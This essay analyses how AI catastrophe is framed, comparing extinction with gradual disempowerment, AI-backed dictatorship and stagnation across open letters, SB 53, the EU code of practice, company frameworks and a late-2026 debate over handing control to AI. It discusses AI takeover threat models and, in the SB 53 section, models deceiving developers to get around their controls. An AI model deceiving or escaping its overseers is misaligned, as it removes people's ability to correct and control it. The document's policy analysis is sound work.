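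Enforcement could also become more intrusive over time. The European Union (EU) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety part of the EU's code of practice expected the obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. However, in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. Under a reporting rule, that growth would mean more paperwork, but under a ban, inspectors would have to watch more and more places and may eventually need the "global surveillance regime" that OpenAI's founders mentioned in May 2023.

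The same problem affects remedies for gradual disempowerment. Governments could tax AI companies heavily and share the money among people who no longer have jobs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this shifts the burden onto the state. People who used to depend on employers would depend on their government, just as it was coming to need them less.

Power would also be concentrated if AI were left uncontrolled. Jedlička notes that seven large American technology companies and a handful of others already control leading AI research. An unrestricted race could leave one company or country far ahead, with no international body to restrain it.

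Controls on AI can also be designed to guard against an entrenched regime. Inspectors could visit large data centres without reading anyone's messages, and rival governments could share authority so that none of them could use the system alone. Kasirzadeh suggests combining central oversight of the most advanced AI with separate monitoring elsewhere. These measures are easier to argue for if people know that such a regime is one of the disasters to avoid. People who are warned only about extinction have no reason to ask who will oversee the inspectors.

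### Would never building advanced AI be a catastrophe?

The most drastic way to prevent extinction by AI is to stop building more powerful systems. Some longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the distant future, argue that stopping for good would itself be an existential catastrophe. Their argument has three steps:

1. A civilisation that never advanced far beyond today's would realise only a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve. This is Nick Bostrom's permanent stagnation.
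2. Without advanced AI, humanity will probably never get much further. Settling other star systems, ending scarcity and guarding against every asteroid and supervolcano may be too difficult for unaided people.
3. Therefore, never building advanced AI would lose almost as much as extinction.

The first step depends on Bostrom's values, but even people who share them should question the rest.

The second step requires AI to be necessary, but most of the evidence for it shows only that AI would be faster. Suppose people could reach technological maturity in 100 years with advanced AI and in 10,000 years without it. The 9,900-year difference is about a thousandth of 1% of the billion years that the Earth might stay habitable. By the same values that make stagnation so terrible, a delay that long hardly matters in itself.

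Delay matters more if something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. If the chance of that is one in 10,000 per century, waiting 10,000 years carries about a 1% risk of extinction. Waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by more than one percentage point. If the chance is 1% per century, perhaps because of engineered diseases and nuclear war, humanity would have about a 63% chance of dying out before the wait ended. The case against waiting therefore depends on how dangerous the world would be without advanced AI, and on whether AI would make it safer.

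The conclusion also applies only to a permanent halt, and a halt, unlike extinction, can end. Suppose stagnation is worth nothing and the only choices are to build powerful AI soon or to stop for now. If the chance of an irreversibly bad future is 46%, as Paul Christiano estimated in 2023, building it soon gives at most a 54% chance of a good one. Stopping is better if people have more than a 54% chance of eventually resuming and getting it right.

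AI development might never resume after a halt because everyone had grown used to life without advanced AI, or because the halt had destroyed the knowledge and industries needed to restart. But a halt would need the support of every major power in every generation to last for thousands of years. It would most plausibly become permanent if some government gained enough power to enforce it indefinitely, like the world government in Bostrom's example of a "crunch". If so, the best protection against stagnation is to ensure that whoever enforces a halt can still be removed.

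The argument is a good reason to set conditions for ending any ban, but not to oppose a temporary one like the six-month pause the letter asked for. Krueger wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems. People could still use existing AI in medicine, engineering and research while they worked out how to build its successors safely.

### What counts as a catastrophe in law

If lawmakers thought only about sudden mass death, slow or bloodless disasters might end up outside the rules. California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from a database of AI policy, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that one of their most advanced models will contribute to either of two results:

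- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it.

The harm must come from "a single incident", and the model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Gradual disempowerment does not fit this definition, because it involves no single incident and perhaps no injury or loss of property. An AI-assisted dictatorship would count only if its rise included such an incident. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, which could matter a great deal if a government used AI to entrench itself by legal means.

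The reporting rules go slightly further. Developers must tell the state if a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. From 2027, a state department must advise every year on whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not its definition of "catastrophic risk".

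The EU's code of practice is much broader. It is voluntary, and companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. Under the European Commission's text, they are to consider risks to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole". Its examples include democratic processes, economic security and concentration of power.

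Slow harm can qualify as a systemic risk under the code, which lists speed as a contributing feature but doesn't require it. Other contributing features are that a risk can trigger further risks, as in Kasirzadeh's account, and that it is "difficult or impossible to reverse". A conscientious company could therefore include permanent dictatorship or gradual disempowerment in its assessment.

The code could also leave the other outcomes out. A systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models and have a significant effect on the EU market, and companies have room to interpret both conditions. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down *a model*. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, every model might stay fully under its owner's control while people in general lost their influence.

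Company frameworks vary too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses "severe harm" and concentrates on three areas of capability, one of them biological and chemical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A slow disaster would meet the last condition if nobody could undo it. The requirement that the danger be measurable is a bigger obstacle, because OpenAI can test whether a model helps someone make a virus, but no test of one model shows how much influence people will have left after thousands of companies have adopted it.

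| Rules | What they cover | Gradual disempowerment | Permanent dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No | Only an incident that meets the threshold |
| EU code of practice | Four specified risks, plus others to health, safety, security, rights and society | Possibly, if a company identifies it | Possibly, as concentration of power |
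| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capabilities that could cause severe harm and meet five conditions | Hard to fit, because it is hard to measure | Not one of the three main areas |

These rules influence one another. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU code. It includes the Californian threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, in turn, describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) still describes the policy as a way to mitigate "catastrophic risks".

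None of this shows that the extinction statement narrowed the law. Anthropic published its policy less than four months after its chief executive signed the statement, but it chose a broader word than "extinction", as the governments at Bletchley did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* presents SB 53 as an attempt to write a state working group's recommendations into law. The bill also sets its threshold at 50 deaths or injuries, which a legislature preoccupied with extinction would have been unlikely to choose.

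The practical needs of regulators better explain the focus on incidents. Regulators have to be able to tell whether something has happened and which company's model was involved. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that gradual loss of control has no single culprit or defining event. Much of the work of managing it must therefore happen after AI leaves the developer, in decisions about how to use AI and how to meet people's economic needs.

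That is a good defence of SB 53, which regulates developers. Tax law, labour law, competition policy and constitutional limits on governments are better tools against slow disasters. But the omission becomes dangerous if politicians believe a law on "catastrophic risk" has dealt with all the permanent dangers of AI.

### If everyone dies

Krueger (2026) gives the most direct reason to accept these losses. Responding to a survey on how people could become more resilient as AI transforms their lives, he objected that the questions assumed people would still be there. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence in every area in roughly five years unless the world changes course, and thinks that people's complete disempowerment and extinction "could be more likely than not". He therefore puts preventing extinction ahead of every other effort at resilience.

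Much of the case for singling out extinction is right. Retraining workers, protecting elections and rewriting constitutions only help if people survive. Extinction is also the only outcome that is certain to be permanent. Calling a dictatorship permanent is a prediction, and many rulers have wrongly expected their regimes to last for centuries. Even a small chance that people could recover from a terrible regime is a reason to prefer that regime to extinction, unless life under it would be worse than no life at all.

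Timing strengthens the case for focusing on extinction. If AI might kill everyone within a few years and technological stagnation would take centuries to do its damage, a sensible government would work on preventing extinction first. It could leave most of the work on stagnation to later generations, who will exist only if the present one avoids extinction.

The need to survive first does not justify putting all the effort into preventing extinction, or ignoring other disasters that could become permanent during the same few years. A small group that gained control of the most powerful AI, for example, might soon become impossible to remove. How much effort each disaster deserves depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be, and how much difference extra work would make.

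Krueger's preferred remedy, a ban on more powerful AI, makes the disagreement smaller. It would help prevent extinction, slow gradual disempowerment, and deny future dictators better tools. If governments adopted such a ban and kept its enforcement accountable, it would matter much less that the public had heard of only one of these dangers.

Governments may adopt weaker measures instead, and those differ in how many disasters they help to prevent. The table gives a rough judgement of six. Three resemble provisions of SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, report serious incidents, and assess risks from using models inside the company.

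| Measure | Extinction caused by rogue AI | Gradual disempowerment | AI-backed dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Helps | Helps | Helps, unless the enforcers entrench themselves |
| Protecting models from theft | Helps | Little effect | Helps against thieves, not against the owners |
| Reporting serious incidents | Helps | Little effect | Helps if reports include misuse by those in power |
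| Checking how companies use their own models | Helps | Helps a little | Helps |
| Making AI obey its developers | Helps | Not enough | May make it worse |
| Legal limits on how governments use AI | Little effect | Helps | Helps |

Five of the six help against extinction, and most of those also help against at least one other disaster. Someone working only to prevent extinction would therefore do a good deal to prevent the others without meaning to. This is a strong reply to the charge that the extinction statement misled people, and it applies to much of AI safety researchers' daily work.

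The choice of warning matters most in the last two rows. Limits on how governments use AI would do little to stop a rogue machine, so people who feared only extinction might not bother with them. They might instead work hard on making AI obedient, which would reduce the risk of a machine takeover. But a perfectly obedient AI would also obey a dictator, even when given orders that a human soldier might refuse.

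## Can a public statement name more than extinction?

The Center for AI Safety could have kept its 22-word sentence and changed only the outcome it named. The table compares "extinction" with the main alternatives. The last two columns are informed guesses, because nobody appears to have tested these words on readers or possible signatories.

| Wording | What it covers | How most readers would probably take it | Who might refuse to sign |
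|---|---|---|---|
| "Extinction" | Everyone's death | Literally, though some would think of a very large disaster | People who fear only disasters that humanity survives |
| "Existential risk" | Every class in Bostrom's scheme | As extinction, or as a vague term for something very serious | People who dislike jargon |
| "Catastrophic risk" | Any very great harm, permanent or not | As a disaster with many deaths | People who want to say plainly that everyone might die |
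| "Loss of control" | AI takeover and gradual disempowerment, but not a human dictatorship | As a machine that nobody can switch off | People who want AI to run things eventually |
| "Disempowerment" | Much the same | Unclear, perhaps as unemployment or political weakness | The same people, and anyone unsure what it means |
| A list of outcomes | Whatever is on it | As a range, with the most dramatic item standing out | Depends on whether "and" or "or" joins the items |

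"Existential" accurately covers everything Bostrom had in mind, but most readers would have understood it to mean only extinction. When OpenAI's founders used the word in May 2023, AI Business took it to mean that superintelligence might wipe out humanity. "Catastrophic" is too broad. The governments at Bletchley accepted it and Bruce Schneier would have too, but someone who expected nothing worse than a huge cyberattack could also sign a statement that used it.

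"Loss of control" can mean two things. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported concern about AI "evading human control", meaning that machines would escape the people who run them. The pause letter's "loss of control of our civilization" could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

Specialists also disagree about what "disempowerment" means. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses it for the result of AI systems seizing power, while Kulveit and colleagues use it for a process that doesn't require a seizure of power. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary that welcomes their paper, reports that its writer had been trying to explain a version of the idea for some time "with little success". A single word in a headline would probably not explain it any better.

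A short list seems more promising. The Center could have written "the risk of extinction or permanent loss of human control from AI", making the sentence 28 words long. Schneier doubted that AI would cause extinction, but he worried about technologies becoming too powerful for our systems of government, so he might have been able to sign this version without misreading it.

If a statement names a second outcome besides extinction, it is hard to make it both easy to sign and informative about what each signatory believes. Joining the two outcomes with "or" makes the statement easier to sign, but a signature then no longer shows that the signatory fears extinction, which was the belief that researchers had been hiding from one another. Joining them with "and" makes a signature show more, but everyone who accepts only one of the two has to refuse.

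### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement with a longer list of outcomes. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

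The statement's preamble lists the outcomes. It first mentions the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, then describes concerns about the race to superintelligence. These range from economic obsolescence and disempowerment, through lost freedom, dignity, civil liberties and control, to threats to national security and "even potential human extinction".

| | Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |
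|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in the statement itself | Extinction | None |
| Outcomes in the preamble | "Most severe risks", not named | Obsolescence, disempowerment, loss of freedom and control, national security risks, extinction |
| Comparison with other dangers | Pandemics and nuclear war | None |
| Demand | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
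| When the demand ends | Not stated | After scientific consensus and strong public support |
| What the organisers wanted to make common knowledge | How many experts take the most severe risks seriously | How many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | All signed | None among the announced signatories |

Like the Center before it, the institute put a short statement under a paragraph of context, and both used the phrase "common knowledge". The Center could therefore have included a list of outcomes in its 2023 preamble without changing its 22-word statement.

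The 2025 list covers much more than extinction. Obsolescence and disempowerment are close to gradual disempowerment, and losses of freedom and civil liberties could add up to a lasting dystopia. But the list doesn't indicate that these losses might be permanent. People can also lose freedom temporarily, as in a month-long curfew, and a reader could easily take most of the list for more of the harms AI already causes. The list omits permanent stagnation and unrecovered collapse, as did all eight warnings of 2023.

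The two conditions for lifting the prohibition do more to cover outcomes other than extinction. Suppose scientists agreed that a superintelligence would keep everyone alive and comfortable forever but would make all the important decisions itself. Someone who feared only extinction would have no further reason to object, but the 2025 signatories would still want to know whether anyone could control it and whether the public wanted to live that way.

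### Who signed, and what the newspapers reported

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) is the institute's announcement, which its website dates to March 2026. The signatories it names include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had all signed the extinction statement, and five Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

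More than 800 leading figures had signed by the day of release, and the total later passed 50,000. In *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 sentence, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

Of the thirteen people quoted in Hardin's announcement, only Russell and Mark Beall used the word "extinction". The actor Stephen Fry, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and the former White House official Jon Wolfsthal all worried about control, and Prince Harry wanted AI to "serve humanity, not replace it". The longer list may partly explain the broader group of supporters, but AI was also far better known in 2025 than in 2023, and the institute had deliberately sought supporters outside science.

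The institute published a poll of Americans at the same time, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, turned the last figure into the claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because some of the other 95% may have been unsure or wanted a race with some rules. None of these three figures shows which outcome people feared.

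Coverage was wide, and the Future of Life Institute's newsletter listed the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, the Guardian and the Washington Post. But readers did not necessarily see the list of outcomes. The headline of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) gives two famous names and the demand, and the story opens with more names. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) also puts the demand in the headline, but its second paragraph repeats much of the list, including the loss of freedom and dignity and the "erosion of human control".

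Two stories can't represent the whole press, but there is reason to expect this pattern, because a headline has room for about one idea. The extinction statement contained no specific policy, so headline writers used the outcome. When signatories ask for a ban, headline writers use the ban, and the reasons for it appear further down the story, if at all.

### Why the company heads were missing

Hardin's announcement does not mention Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis or Dario Amodei. The institute advertised the support of the musician will.i.am and would hardly have left out the head of OpenAI, so the three had almost certainly not signed. None of them appears to have explained why.

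The new statement listed more outcomes than the sentence they signed in 2023, and it also included a demand for a prohibition. The prohibition is much more likely to have kept them from signing, because it would have stopped the work their companies existed to do. The list was only in the preamble, and their companies had already said similar things. OpenAI had warned of "disempowerment" in July 2023, and Amodei had written about the danger of tyranny backed by AI. The pause letter had also included a request that they stop, and none of them was on its list of prominent signatories either.

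Amodei (2026) hinted at his reasons three months later in *The Adolescence of Technology*, though he was not writing about the statement. He complained that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, calling for "extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them" in language that reminded him of religion or science fiction. Both complaints would apply more naturally to a ban or a prediction of doom than to a list that includes civil liberties.

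In Hardin's announcement, Russell tried to make the demand sound milder. He said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think could cause extinction. But the text uses the word "prohibition", and no company could have met its two conditions in 2025. His defence also relies on extinction, the only outcome named in the 2023 sentence.

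A better test would be a statement that combined the 2025 preamble with the mild demand of 2023, which nobody seems to have tried. If Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, that would show that an organiser can list more outcomes without losing the company heads' signatures.

### "Everyone Dies"

A month before the institute published its list, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains only one condition and one outcome.

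Their main defence of this wording is that they mean it, and they write in the introduction that it is not hyperbole. They expect an AI takeover to kill everyone, so in their view a world of powerless survivors would be at most a short stage on the way to extinction. Adding it to the title would make their forecast less accurate.

Writing in TIME in 2023, Yudkowsky also gave a practical reason for naming extinction. He argued that governments would agree to drastic measures, such as an airstrike on a data centre, only if they expected their own children to die otherwise. A warning about lost dignity would not justify such measures.

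The first defence depends on the forecast being correct. Someone who agrees with Paul Christiano that about half of takeovers would leave most people alive for at least ten years could not honestly use the title, even if it sold well. The second has a similar weakness, because a politician who comes to believe an AI would spare people might conclude the danger has passed.

Supporters of the book's argument can name a second outcome in one more sentence without weakening either warning. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), written by a signatory, repeats the book's title and explains that "dies" means that "probably everyone on the planet literally dies". The next paragraph says the risks of everyone dying and of "losing control over the future" should be very low before anybody builds superintelligence.

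### Should people ever hand over control?

In November 2026, an argument about whether humanity should let superintelligent AI make some of its decisions became a news story. This was an outcome that people could survive, and it made the news without any open letter.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the subject in a lecture at Harvard in October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his claim that the industry largely accepts a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. He said people accept it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

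In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Teslo (2026) describes people who go further and see such a future as success. Teslo calls their view "handoverism", in which humanity survives but entrusts its direction to AI. One example is the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits a post by the venture capitalist Bill Gurley on 16 November with introducing the term to many more people.

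Teslo also quotes an employee of a big AI laboratory who expected AI to permanently disempower humanity and hoped that the AI would be benevolent. This was not his preferred outcome, but he thought it "much better" than everyone dying, which he feared most. He could have sincerely signed the extinction statement. He might have hesitated over one that also condemned permanent loss of control, and Alexander might have refused to sign it. In this one respect, people who would disagree over a broader statement can agree on one about extinction.

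The dispute reached general news after Levent Alpoge, an Anthropic employee, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which he had produced by guiding the company's model Claude. The main positions were:

- *Alexandr Wang*, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes him as wanting technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment".
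- *Some Anthropic employees* think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. This comes from unnamed people whom Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited in Axios on 25 November. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.
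- *Dario Amodei* called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, he thinks handing governance to AI is "a terrible idea", but has a "mixed" view of letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.
- *Sam Altman* also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported in Newsweek. He said that a cure for cancer in exchange for "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be a terrible sales pitch.

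None of the three executives defended handing over government, and two rejected it in the same words. The headline on Mills's story was about "surrendering human free will", but the sources had described giving up "some decision-making power", which is much less. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by the report.

Amodei's earlier remarks are also milder in context. In February he said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills notes that Amodei also expected many cases where people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans around, but he was talking about research laboratories, where a professor now directs graduate students. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quoted the prediction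 without mentioning laboratories, which makes it sound like a plan for society.

Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without "actually doing anything different in their products". The challenge is reasonable, since all these companies sell systems that take over more and more work. But his own distinction between governing and completing tasks is hard to maintain. A ministry can let AI assess benefit claims, a bank can let it approve loans and an army can let it plan supplies without anyone voting to hand over the country. After enough of these decisions, people might no longer run much, which is how Kulveit and colleagues expect gradual disempowerment to happen. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears a world in which "there are still clouds and trees and cats" but nobody understands finance, politics or science any more.

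Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objected that no public had ever voted to build a technology meant to replace its labour. On this view, a democratic process would first decide whether to build it at all. This objection is very close to the "public buy-in" of the 2025 statement, and Amodei's distinction between governance and tasks does not address it.

Five days after the Axios report, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that people might be unable to control even "perfectly aligned AI" if it were vastly beyond human understanding.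 Such an AI would presumably not kill anyone, so this argument for limits does not depend on extinction. Wang had similarly rejected the idea that "the only problem to solve is how to do it safely", as quoted in IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026).

On the same day, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Neither company accepted a prohibition, but both had now argued publicly for keeping people in control. This makes it even less likely that the words "disempowerment" and "control" had kept their leaders from signing in 2025.

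Commercial rivalry probably helped the story spread. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time a week earlier, and its competitors had an obvious interest in presenting themselves as the companies on humanity's side. Reporters could also write about named executives disagreeing with one another, which is easier than writing about a preamble. They also mentioned extinction. The Straits Times, for example, put Evan Hubinger's remark that AI "could kill all humans" in the middle of its report. But they rarely discussed whether people who handed over control could ever take it back.
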